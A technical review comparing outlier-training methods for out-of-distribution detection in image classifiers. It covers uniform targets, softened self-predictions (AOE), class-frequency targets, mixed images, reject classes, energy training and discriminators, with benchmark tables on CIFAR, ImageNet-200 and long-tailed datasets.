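For a single outlier trained alone, F and F′ are the same, so F · F′ is positive and the gaps shrink, as in the proposition. A normal batch also contains labelled examples. Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks gives a school bus logits of 0, 0 and 1, and a labelled truck in the batch has the same features as the bus.

| Input | Gradient for cat | Gradient for dog | Gradient for truck |
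|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, uniform target | −0.121 | −0.121 | 0.243 |
| Truck, correct label | 0.212 | 0.212 | −0.424 |
| Sum with β = 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | −0.181 |

The sum raises the truck logit and lowers the other two, so the gap widens for the school bus. Training stops widening it when the truck probability reaches 2/3, which is also the ideal classifier's prediction for an input equally likely to be a labelled truck or an outlier.

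The network's predictions can therefore still reflect an outlier's resemblance to a class after training if the network has trouble telling the two apart. If it can tell them apart, removing this resemblance from its predictions lowers its confidence on the outlier, which is what the threshold detector needs. The contradictory gradients may still harm the classifier. *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists them as one of three ways training on outliers can hurt learning of the labelled classes.

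### The bound on separation

Wan and colleagues define separation, Δ, as the average confidence on in-distribution inputs minus the average confidence on OOD inputs. Their Theorem 1 bounds it using each input's lead, the gap between its two largest logits:

Δ ≤ σ(μ_in) − g(μ_out) − ½ g′(μ_out) ν² + R

μ_in and μ_out are the average leads on in-distribution and OOD inputs, ν² is the variance of the lead on OOD inputs, and R is a remainder. σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the highest confidence possible with a lead of t, when only one other class has non-negligible probability. g(t) = 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵗ) is the lowest, when all the other classes tie.

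The formula doesn't support their reading of the bound as a trade-off, in which shrinking the lead on OOD inputs increases separation at first, but shrinking it too far makes the variance term subtract too much. The proof assumes that μ_out is at most ln(K − 1), or 2.20 for ten classes, and in that range both subtracted terms fall as μ_out falls. With ten classes and a variance of 1, they add up to 0.575 at an average lead of 2, 0.321 at 1 and 0.220 at 0.5. If the average lead is zero, every lead must be zero, so the variance term vanishes and only 0.1 is left. Apart from the remainder, the bound is therefore highest for uniform predictions.

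The remainder, R, is also a problem. The derivation replaces one derivative of g with a larger one, which by itself would invalidate the inequality, and moves the difference into R. That difference is proportional to ν², like the variance term, so there is no reason to treat R as negligible. Even a sound upper bound could not show that uniform targets give worse separation, because the actual separation may be far below the bound.

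A second argument, in the paper's appendix, compares possible targets with the "true" relation between an outlier and the classes, defined as the network's own prediction plus a little noise. Under that definition, a softened copy of the prediction is bound to be closer to the true relation than a uniform distribution is. By the same standard, the best target would be almost identical to the original prediction, even if that prediction was overconfident.

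### Softened predictions as targets

The method that Wan and colleagues propose, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), uses the network's own prediction as the target after softening it. It divides the outlier's logits z by a temperature T above 1 before applying the softmax. The outlier part of the loss is

A(softmax(z/T), U) + A(softmax(z), softmax(z/T))

where A measures the difference between two distributions, for example by KL divergence. The first term pulls the softened prediction towards uniform, and the second pulls the ordinary prediction towards the softened one. Training learns T along with the weights, within limits of 1 and 10, and the finished classifier does not use it. An alternating version updates T using the first term and then the weights using the second.

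With T = 2, the bicycle with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a target of 73.6% cat, 16.4% dog and 10.0% horse. If this target is held fixed, the gradients are 0.200, −0.118 and −0.082, about a third as large as those of the uniform penalty. One step of size 1 slightly widens the gap between the dog and horse logits, from 1 to 1.04, whereas the uniform penalty narrows it to 0.97.

A softened target shrinks the lead less per step than a uniform target does (Theorem 2 and its corollary), but AOE still leads to a uniform prediction for an outlier on its own. The softened target always gives the leading class less probability than the prediction does and the least likely class more, so the target and prediction match only when all the logits are equal. Any lasting difference between the two methods must come from the balance with the labelled data.

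### Gains and the random-label control

The table shows FPR95 on the OpenOOD benchmark for ResNet-18 with different outlier targets. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

| Target for outliers | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Outlier Exposure) | 19.84 ± 0.95 | 13.13 ± 0.53 | 30.73 ± 0.11 | 54.82 ± 2.79 |
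| One random class | 20.54 ± 0.13 | 15.47 ± 0.91 | 30.99 ± 0.36 | 51.23 ± 2.16 |
| Random soft labels | 19.20 ± 1.09 | 14.04 ± 0.61 | 30.39 ± 0.19 | 50.19 ± 4.28 |
| Own prediction, T fixed at 4.5 | 18.70 ± 0.93 | 11.35 ± 1.24 | 31.92 ± 1.82 | 46.30 ± 9.58 |
| Own prediction, T learned (AOE) | 17.44 ± 0.05 | 10.62 ± 1.50 | 30.09 ± 0.21 | 46.12 ± 2.26 |

AOE has the lowest FPR95 in every column, but the gains vary widely. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, FPR95 falls by 0.6 points and AUROC stays at 88.3%. On ImageNet-200, FPR95 falls from 52.6% to 50.8% for near-OOD inputs and from 35.2% to 33.1% for far-OOD inputs. The gains in the paper's abstract are slightly larger in some cases because they are based on the better of the joint and alternating versions for each test.

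The largest gain, 8.7 points on far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, comes mostly from one test set. FPR95 on SVHN house numbers fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points for AOE. The average gain on the other three far-OOD sets was 2.6 points. The far-OOD gain also depended on the network and was only 1.3 points for a Wide ResNet and 2.1 for DenseNet.

This pattern does not fit the school-bus explanation well. CIFAR-10 photographs often resemble some CIFAR-100 classes more than others, and house numbers do not, yet FPR95 on CIFAR-10 photographs fell only from 61.3% to 59.9%. DOE, which transforms the outliers to make them harder but keeps the uniform target, had a far-OOD FPR95 of 45.4% for CIFAR-100, about the same as AOE. On near-OOD inputs it was clearly worse than AOE, at 37.8%.

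Random labels contain no information about resemblance, and their average gradient equals that of the uniform penalty. As expected, they came close to Outlier Exposure on near-OOD inputs. On far-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, they did 3.6 to 4.6 points better than Outlier Exposure, about half of AOE's gain, but the spreads are too large to be sure the difference is real.

AOE outperforms random labels, so the network's own prediction is a better target than an arbitrary one. The reason may not be that the prediction reflects which classes an outlier resembles, because AOE also corrects outliers more gently. Shuffling the classes in each softened target would test this better, since it would keep the target's entropy but remove the resemblance. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the outliers are far from all the classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform.

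### Unequal class sizes

Uniform targets have a different problem when some classes have many more training images than others. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested training the classifier to predict the class frequencies on outliers instead, but kept the uniform target because it worked well enough on their datasets.

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that the target should be the class frequencies. If an OOD input contains no information about the known classes, Bayes' rule gives each class a probability equal to its overall frequency, which is 1/K when the K classes are the same size. The school bus violates this assumption because its appearance favours one class. Wan and colleagues also object to uniform targets, but they want to use the resemblance between outliers and classes, which Jiang and colleagues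 assume doesn't exist.

If a classifier is trained to predict the class frequencies on outliers, the detector's score must change too. Suppose 90% of the training images are cats, 9% are dogs and 1% are horses. A perfectly trained classifier would predict 90% cat for a bicycle, and a threshold on confidence would probably accept it. Jiang and colleagues instead subtract each class's frequency from its predicted probability and use the largest difference as the score. The bicycle scores 0, and a horse recognized with 70% confidence scores 0.69. The drawback is that even a cat recognized with 100% confidence scores only 0.10.

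They tested such corrections on networks trained without outliers, using a subset of ImageNet with unequal class sizes. Subtracting the class frequencies raised the threshold detector's average AUROC only from 60.0% to 60.7%. The correction helped GradNorm more. This detector measures how strongly the weights would change in response to KL(U ‖ P), and replacing U with the class frequencies raised its AUROC from 71.3% to 76.1%.

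#### What happens to the rare classes

In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on networks trained with outliers. They used CIFAR-10-LT, a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class, airplane, has 100 times as many training images as the rarest, truck.

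| Training | AUROC, equal classes | AUROC, unequal classes | FPR95, equal classes | FPR95, unequal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.9% | 72.3% | 52.5% | 66.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 96.7% | 89.9% | 14.6% | 34.8% |

With the long-tailed training set, Outlier Exposure's FPR95 more than doubles, though the method still does much better than ordinary training. The uniform target can't be the only cause, because ordinary training, which has no target for outliers, also gets worse. The long-tailed set is also only about a quarter as large, which would make any classifier worse.

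In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) counted detection errors by class. Detectors tended to reject in-distribution inputs from rare classes, and the OOD inputs they accepted tended to be those the classifier assigned to common classes. The features of rare classes such as horse and ship overlapped heavily with those of OOD inputs, while the features of airplanes, automobiles and birds stayed well separated.

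The formula for the ideal classifier explains the first kind of error. In CIFAR-10-LT, trucks make up about 0.4% of the training images and airplanes about 40%. Suppose that 0.4% of the outliers look just like trucks, and let β = 1. If the classes were equal in size, a truck would have p(i | x) = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.004), or 96%. In the long-tailed set, the probability is only 50%, because truck-like images are as common among the outliers as in the labelled data. This drop occurs whatever target the outliers are given.

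Matching the class frequencies doesn't help the plain threshold detector here. With uniform targets, the ideal confidence is 55% for the truck and 10% for an obvious outlier. With class-frequency targets, the truck's confidence falls to about 50% and the outlier's rises to 40%, the frequency of airplanes. Subtracting the frequencies, as Jiang and colleagues do, restores the difference, giving scores of about 0.50 for the truck and 0 for the outlier.

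#### Tests of other targets

The evidence on targets based on class frequencies is mixed. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning*, Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) say that earlier studies found these targets more effective than uniform ones. But they warn that such targets can increase the bias towards common classes, and they replace the uniform target with a reject class.

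In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the method of Jiang and colleagues had a higher AUROC than Outlier Exposure on the long-tailed versions of both CIFAR-10 (92.1% vs. 89.8%) and CIFAR-100 (76.0% vs. 72.9%). Liu and colleagues describe the method as a correction applied to a trained model, so these gains don't show what a different training target would do.

Their own method corrects the estimated probability that an input is in-distribution. It multiplies this probability by a factor that is larger when the predicted class is rare, and learns a further adjustment for each class and input. Adding it to Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10-LT from 89.9% to 91.5%. When the method was applied to a separate in-distribution detector, correcting with class frequencies alone lowered the AUROC slightly, from 90.1% to 89.8%, but including the learned adjustment raised it to 92.2%.

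Only AUROC is safe to compare across these papers. For Outlier Exposure with class re-weighting, Wang and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both report an AUROC of 89.34% on CIFAR-10-LT, but their FPR95 figures are 37.1% and 56.2%. The two groups probably count different inputs as positive.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) calls the uniform distribution "an ineffective prior" for long-tailed data, while *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still uses it as the target for outliers.

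### Targets for mixed images

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) gives intermediate targets to intermediate images. It blends a labelled image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, and blends their targets in the same proportion:

x̃ = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out

ỹ = λ y + (1 − λ) U

Here y puts all its probability on the correct class. An equal blend of a cat image and a bicycle image has a target of 66.7% cat, 16.7% dog and 16.7% horse. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the labelled image plus β times the cross-entropy on the blend. The target has the same form as the ideal classifier's prediction, with the blending proportion λ in place of p(i | x). Training draws λ at random for each pair.

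In the tests by Wan and colleagues, MixOE did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on most measures. Its near-OOD FPR95 was 51.5% for CIFAR-10 and 58.0% for ImageNet-200, compared with 19.8% and 52.6% for Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-10, MixOE was also slightly worse than ordinary training, which had an FPR95 of 48.2%. One possible reason is that MixOE rarely trains on unblended outliers, and real test images are not blends. AOE's softened targets improved MixOE, but only lowered its CIFAR-10 FPR95 to 47.1%.

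MixOE is meant for classes that differ only in fine details. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa, 2025) studies this setting with photographs of birds, aircraft and butterflies, training on some of the species or models and holding out the others as OOD inputs. Its method blends the logits rather than the images, λz_in + (1 − λ)z_out, and applies the cross-entropy with target ỹ to the result. An optional consistency term penalizes the distance between these blended logits and the network's logits for the blended image.

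| Method | Birds: FPR95 | Birds: accuracy | Aircraft: FPR95 | Aircraft: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 84.9% | 1.2% | 88.7% |
| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 82.8% | 5.9% | 85.8% |
| MixOE with consistency term | 0.4% | 79.6% | 0.5% | 89.2% |
| Logit mixing with consistency term | 0.8% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 89.2% |

Blending the logits alone made detection worse, possibly because no single set of logits minimises every part of the loss. Suppose there are three classes, the outlier's logits are equal, and the labelled image's correct logit exceeds the other two by a. An equal blend matches its target when a is 2.8, and a blend with λ = 0.9 matches its target when a is 3.7, but ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as a grows.

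The consistency term produced most of the improvement regardless of the kind of blending, but it reduced accuracy on birds. On butterflies, it barely changed MixOE's FPR95, which went from 1.4% to 1.6%. The comparison does not include plain Outlier Exposure, so it can't show whether blended targets are better than uniform ones. The error rates are also so low that a few images could change the ranking.

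### Adding to the uniform target

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the uniform target but add a penalty, because they observed that some outliers still receive higher confidence than labelled images. The penalty shrinks as the classifier's confidence on the labelled images in a batch rises above its confidence on the outliers, and it disappears once the gap is large enough. They report better detection than several variants of Outlier Exposure. As printed, though, the formula sums over all pairs of labelled images and outliers but divides only by the number of labelled images. With 128 labelled images and the largest margin tried, 0.9, the penalty disappears once the typical gap is about 8 percentage points.

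The Objectosphere loss of Dhamija and colleagues, from 2018, acts on the features instead. It keeps cross-entropy for labelled inputs and the uniform target for outliers, and adds a weighted term based on the length of the feature vector F:

- for a labelled input, max(ξ − ‖F‖, 0)²
- for an outlier, ‖F‖²

The designer chooses the minimum length ξ. If ξ is 50, a labelled digit whose features have a length of 40 adds 100 to the term, and one with a length of 60 adds nothing. An outlier adds nothing only if its features are all zero.

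When an outlier's prediction is already uniform, the uniform penalty has no gradient, but the length term still pulls the outlier's feature vector towards zero. That vector can be long if it lies at right angles to all the class weight vectors. The length term also gives the detector a way to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A euro coin showing its common side and a poker chip can both have uniform predictions, but the loss favours a long feature vector for the coin and a short one for the chip.

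Dhamija and colleagues found that MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with their losses handled unfamiliar inputs, such as Devanagari characters and house numbers, better than classifiers trained the ordinary way. On MNIST, the uniform target alone made the features of unfamiliar inputs far shorter than those of digits, so the length term could add little.

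## The uniform penalty compared with a reject class and an energy score

Every target discussed so far spreads an outlier's probability over the K known classes. Two other methods train on the same outliers without requiring a uniform prediction. One adds a "none of these" class, and the other trains the classifier to keep the overall level of its logits lower on outliers than on normal inputs.

### A class for outliers

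A reject class adds one output to the network, and every outlier gets the label K+1. The loss is cross-entropy throughout:

E_in[−ln P(y | x)] + β · E_out[−ln P(K+1 | x)]

Lee and colleagues tested this loss with β = 1. With a reject class, softmax covers K+1 logits, so the probabilities of the K known classes can all be small at once.

For an outlier, the gradient for each known class k is pₖ, and the gradient for the reject class is p_{K+1} − 1. The bicycle has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse. If its reject logit is 0, the four gradients are 0.920, 0.046, 0.017 and −0.983, so a training step mainly lowers the cat logit and raises the reject logit. But the network can also reject the bicycle without changing the other logits. If the reject logit rises to 10, the reject probability is 99.7%, and cat is still 55 times as likely as horse. The reject class can therefore preserve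 the resemblance to known classes that Wan and colleagues say the uniform penalty erases.

A detector can use either of two scores from a network with K known classes and a reject class, K+1. The familiarity score is 1 − P(K+1 | x), and the product score is the largest probability among the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal classifier gives the reject class a probability of 1 − p(i | x), where p(i | x) is the probability that the input is in-distribution, and gives known class k a probability of p(i | x) · p(k | x, i). Its familiarity score is therefore p(i | x), and its product score is p(i | x) · m(x), where m(x) is the probability of the most likely class if the input is in-distribution.

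Dividing the reject probability equally among the known classes turns this ideal prediction into the one the confidence loss produces. The conversion can't be reversed, because the confidence loss can give an ambiguous coin and a poker chip the same uniform prediction. With 20 countries, the product score distinguishes them, at 5% for the coin and 0 for the chip.

### Energy training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the energy of an input as its score:

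E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A low energy indicates a familiar input, so the detector accepts inputs for which −E(x) is above a threshold. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of −6, −9 and −10, but the first set has an energy of −4.07 and the second has an energy of 5.93. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, states that the logarithm of the confidence equals the energy plus the largest logit.

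The energy score can be applied to an ordinary classifier, but on its own it does not clearly improve on confidence. In the 2026 tests by Wan and colleagues, it improved the far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 77.8% to 79.8% but worsened the near-OOD FPR95 for CIFAR-10 from 48.2% to 61.3%.

Energy training uses outliers to widen the difference. It keeps cross-entropy on labelled inputs and adds

λ · (E_in[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_out[max(0, m_out − E(x))²])

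The designer chooses two margins, with m_in below m_out. A normal input adds to the loss if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier does if its energy is below m_out. Training with the energy score requires setting both margins and λ, so Salehi and colleagues' description of the score as free of hyperparameters applies only to the score itself.

Suppose the energy margins are −20 for familiar inputs and −5 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar bicycle photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0 adds nothing to the loss, because its energy of −4.07 is already above −5. A familiar cat photograph with the same logits adds 254λ, so training raises its logits. The bicycle's softmax confidence can stay at 93.6%, because the detector uses the energy instead.

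The ideal energy is easy to derive. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so the best energy and the best class probabilities can be found separately. With equal weight on normal inputs and outliers, the energy at x has to minimize

p(i | x) · (E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i | x)) · (m_out − E)²

The loss is lowest when the energy E(x) equals the weighted average p(i | x) · m_in + (1 − p(i | x)) · m_out. The score −E(x) therefore increases linearly with p(i | x) and ranks inputs in the same order. The class probabilities are those of an ordinary classifier, p(k | x, i). A system that rejects inputs by energy but also displays the softmax confidence could still show 100% "truck" for a pickup truck it has rejected.

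### A discriminator beside the classifier

The most direct way to estimate p(i | x) is to train a binary discriminator, a network with one output that separates normal inputs from outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a single network K outputs for the classes and one for the discriminator. The class outputs have their own softmax, trained only on labelled inputs, and the discriminator has its own cross-entropy loss, so the two tasks influence each other only through the shared layers. Multiplying the discriminator's output by the classifier's confidence gives the product score.

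The table gives the ideal scores for two pictures from the earlier ten-class example. The cat-or-dog photograph has p(i | x) = 0.9 and m(x) = 0.5, and the pickup truck has p(i | x) = 0.5 and m(x) = 1. The energy margins are again −20 and −5.

| Method and score | Ideal value | Cat-or-dog photograph | Pickup truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss, confidence | p(i \| x) · m(x) + (1 − p(i \| x))/K | 0.46 | 0.55 |
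| Reject class or discriminator, familiarity | p(i \| x) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Reject class or discriminator, product | p(i \| x) · m(x) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Energy training, −E(x) | linear in p(i \| x) | 18.5 | 12.5 |

Familiarity and energy rank the two pictures correctly. The product score gets the order wrong, as confidence does, but by a smaller margin. With K classes, the product score is never more than 1/K below confidence, so with 100 classes the two scores are almost the same.

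Class certainty matters most when the OOD inputs at test time differ from the training outliers. Much of the disagreement about the reject class arises because some scores include class certainty and others don't.

### The early disagreement

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues found that the reject class performed worse than the confidence loss. They scored inputs by familiarity for the classifier with a reject class and by confidence for the one trained with the confidence loss.

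| OOD test inputs | Rejected, reject class | Rejected, confidence loss | AUROC, reject class | AUROC, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (used as outliers) | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% | 9.9% | 5.2% | 31.8% |
| LSUN | 0.0% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 34.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 14.1% |

The paper's text says that the classifier learned to classify SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, but the table indicates the opposite. It marks SVHN as the outlier set, and the 80.56% accuracy it lists for the confidence loss is the figure the paper gives elsewhere for CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore used the pair of datasets on which the confidence loss had already failed.

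Lee and colleagues blamed overfitting, arguing that a network that models the outliers explicitly becomes too specialized in them. The ideal scores fit this explanation. With house numbers as the only outliers, a good estimate of p(i | x) would be close to 1 for other photographs. The familiarity score depends only on this estimate, whereas confidence also reflects how certain the classifier is about the class.

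Rounding may have made the reject class's results worse. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − P(K+1 | x) rounds to 1 whenever the reject probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so many photographs could have tied at the top score. But even at the best threshold, the detector was right only 51.3% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, where guessing would give 50%.

Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained larger networks with house numbers as the only outliers and used several scores. The table gives averages over the other OOD test sets. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted.

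| Method and score | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss, confidence | 63.7% | 88.4% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| Reject class, familiarity | 54.3% | 83.6% | 77.2% | 66.6% |
| Reject class, product | 63.0% | 89.6% | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Shared discriminator, familiarity | 73.0% | 58.5% | 82.1% | 55.6% |
| Shared discriminator, product | 46.3% | 90.2% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

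The total collapse did not recur for the reject class. Familiarity had a much lower AUROC than confidence on both tasks, but scoring the same reject-class networks by the product removed most or all of the difference. Lee and colleagues were therefore right that the familiarity score can become too specialized, but their result is weak evidence against the reject class itself. The FPR95 in the last row is low (46.3%) mostly because that network rejected all of the uniform noise, which the confidence-loss network almost always accepted.

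#### Outliers close to the data

Vernekar and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their two-dimensional experiments. When the outliers lay close to the two clusters, a network with a reject class assigned distant points to that class, whereas the confidence loss failed on many of them. When the outliers covered the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better.

They argue that far from the data, a ReLU network becomes confident in the class whose logit has the steepest slope, and that this is harmless if that class is the reject class. In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A is at −1, class B is at 1 and the outliers are at −3 and 3. If the logits are −2.5x for A, 2.5x for B and 7.5|x| − 10 for the reject class, the network gives B a probability of 98.7% at x = 1 and the reject class 99.3% at x = 3. At x = 5, where the earlier network gave A a probability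 of 99.3%, the reject class gets more than 99.9999%.

With a reject class, a small error in a slope does no harm, because the reject logit only has to have the largest slope. For the uniform penalty to work at any distance, the slopes of the known classes must be exactly equal. Energy training is intermediate in strictness. It requires every logit to level off or fall with distance, because if any logit keeps rising, the energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar.

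Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that training will find a reject class with the steepest slope. They also suggest that Lee and colleagues got poor results because their generated outliers did not follow the boundary of the data well. The reject-class test used a real dataset of house numbers as its outliers, so generated outliers can't explain its results. But house numbers don't surround the CIFAR-10 data either, so the point about following the boundary still applies.

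#### Large outlier datasets

Hendrycks and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure improved classifiers with a reject class, but not enough to make them competitive with detectors based on the ordinary K classes. They give no figures for the reject class and do not say how they scored it.

The paper does report figures for a related design, the confidence branch, which is an extra output that estimates how far the network's prediction can be trusted. Training this output with outliers raised its AUROC from 86.9% to 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 90.6% on Tiny ImageNet. The uniform penalty reached 97.8% and 92.2% in the paper's main experiments, but the training code was different, so this comparison is also rough.

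### A controlled comparison

None of these studies changed only the loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues came much closer in their main experiments, which used a Wide ResNet for the CIFAR tasks, the same 100-epoch schedule and a weight of 1 on the outliers. They compared the methods in five settings. Four paired CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with outliers from OpenImages or 80 Million Tiny Images. The fifth used a ResNet-50 trained on nine groups of ImageNet animals, with the other ImageNet classes as outliers.

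The table gives the average FPR95 over all five settings. For the two OpenImages settings, it also gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs, except for ordinary training, which has a single run.

| Method and score | Five settings | CIFAR-10, OpenImages | CIFAR-100, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 60.83% | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure, confidence | 19.53% | 15.5 ± 0.3% | 35.2 ± 0.8% |
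| Reject class, familiarity | 19.29% | 19.2 ± 0.3% | 31.1 ± 0.4% |
| Reject class, product | 19.58% | 16.0 ± 0.6% | 35.5 ± 2.1% |
| Shared discriminator, familiarity | 18.89% | 20.5 ± 0.5% | 32.2 ± 0.2% |
| Shared discriminator, product | 18.35% | 16.3 ± 0.4% | 33.1 ± 0.6% |

Adding the extra term from confidence, (1 − p(i | x))/K, to the reject-class score gives 19.62%, almost the same as the product. All the methods that use outliers are within 1.3 points of one another, while ordinary training is more than 40 points worse. The choice of score matters more than the choice between a reject class and a uniform target. Familiarity was worse on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100, both by several times the spread between runs. These differences nearly cancel in the average.

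The comparison is strictly controlled in only three of the five settings. For 80 Million Tiny Images, the ordinary and Outlier Exposure networks were models that Hendrycks and colleagues had already published.

Energy training is missing from the five-setting average because Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test it on the ImageNet animals. Across the other four settings, it averages 24.1%, compared with 23.3% for Outlier Exposure. Liu, Wang and colleagues had reported that energy training's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 10.55% lower than Outlier Exposure's. When Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the published models on their own test sets, the difference was much smaller, with an FPR95 of 33.0% for energy training and 34.9% for Outlier Exposure. With OpenImages as outliers, energy training was slightly worse than Outlier Exposure on both tasks, but it had only ten epochs of fine-tuning, while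 the other methods trained with outliers from the start.

#### Gains from shared layers

The shared network also shows that training on outliers can make confidence better at detecting them, even when the loss sets no target for confidence on those outliers. The classifier's own loss used only labelled images, but its confidence alone gave an average FPR95 of 34.9% over the five settings, compared with 60.8% for ordinary training. The only difference in the total loss was the discriminator's term, which trained the same layers on outliers. The improvement was unstable on CIFAR-100 with OpenImages, where FPR95 averaged 56.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

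Training the discriminator and the classifier as separate networks worked less well. Their combined score had an FPR95 of 41.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 33.1% for the shared network in the same experiment.

### What the averages hide

The averages look good partly because several test sets are very easy. With CIFAR-10 as the task and OpenImages as outliers, Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 0% on classrooms and on both kinds of noise, and 0.5% on faces. Results on the harder sets differ much more between methods:

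| Classes learned | OOD test inputs | Ordinary | Outlier Exposure | Reject class, familiarity | Reject class, product | Energy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 47.87% | 9.58% | 2.36% | 7.51% | 10.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 54.05% | 72.00% | 55.16% | 65.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.50% | 47.36% | 11.58% | 37.06% | 39.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 80.55% | 84.64% | 93.94% | 84.50% | 92.76% |

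Familiarity was by far the best score for house numbers but the worst for images from the other CIFAR dataset. The CIFAR-100 network with a reject class accepted 94% of CIFAR-10 images at a threshold that accepts 95% of its own classes, so it barely distinguished the two. The shared discriminator did even worse, with an AUROC of 47.8% on the same images. Outlier Exposure also accepted more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary training did, averaging 83.5% over five runs, which is about three points worse.

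The source of the images probably explains much of this, as in the OpenOOD results. The OpenImages photographs come from a different collection than CIFAR, so a network can learn to tell the two collections apart and accept any image that looks like CIFAR's. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme case, where using a different resizing method for the outliers was enough for the discriminator to reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything useful for other test sets.

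The difference between scores nearly disappeared when the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR's images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 images, FPR95 with the familiarity score fell from 72.0% to 24.8%, slightly below the 26.1% of Outlier Exposure. With energy training, it fell from 65.6% to 30.0%. As in the 2018 experiments, these gains may be overstated, because the outliers probably included pictures of CIFAR-100's categories. For CIFAR-100 classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 images, changing the source prevented the worst results, but every method's FPR95 was still close to 80% or higher.

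NTOM trains a reject class on outliers selected for their difficulty, but this did not stop it from accepting CIFAR-10 images. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was lower than Outlier Exposure's (32.6% compared with 34.9%), but it accepted more CIFAR-10 images (90.6% compared with 79.8%).

### The reject class in 2026

Wan and colleagues report OpenOOD results for both Outlier Exposure and OCL, a recent method that assigns outliers to class K+1. Both are baselines for their own method, AOE, so they had no obvious reason to favour one over the other. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

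| Classes learned | Test group | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | FPR95, OCL | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.84 ± 0.95% | 22.64 ± 0.88% | 94.82% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.13 ± 0.53% | 14.44 ± 1.21% | 96.00% | 96.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.73 ± 0.11% | 30.49 ± 0.47% | 88.30% | 88.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.82 ± 2.79% | 51.10 ± 3.12% | 81.41% | 83.67% |
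| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 52.55 ± 0.51% | 51.64 ± 0.52% | 84.51% | 84.21% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.18 ± 0.63% | 34.30 ± 1.53% | 88.21% | 89.78% |

Neither method is consistently better. Outlier Exposure has the lower FPR95 on CIFAR-10, and OCL has the lower FPR95 on the other two tasks, mostly by amounts similar to the spread between runs. OCL's most consistent advantage is in far-OOD AUROC, which is 0.7 to 2.3 points higher on all three tasks. On ImageNet-200, however, ordinary training has a slightly higher far-OOD AUROC than either method.

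### Choosing a method

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product score, from either a reject class or a shared discriminator, as "the safest option" when it is unclear what inputs a classifier will receive. The score can recognize ambiguous but familiar inputs, which confidence can't always do, and it depends less on the training outliers than familiarity does. They leave open whether confidence is fundamentally better in some situations.

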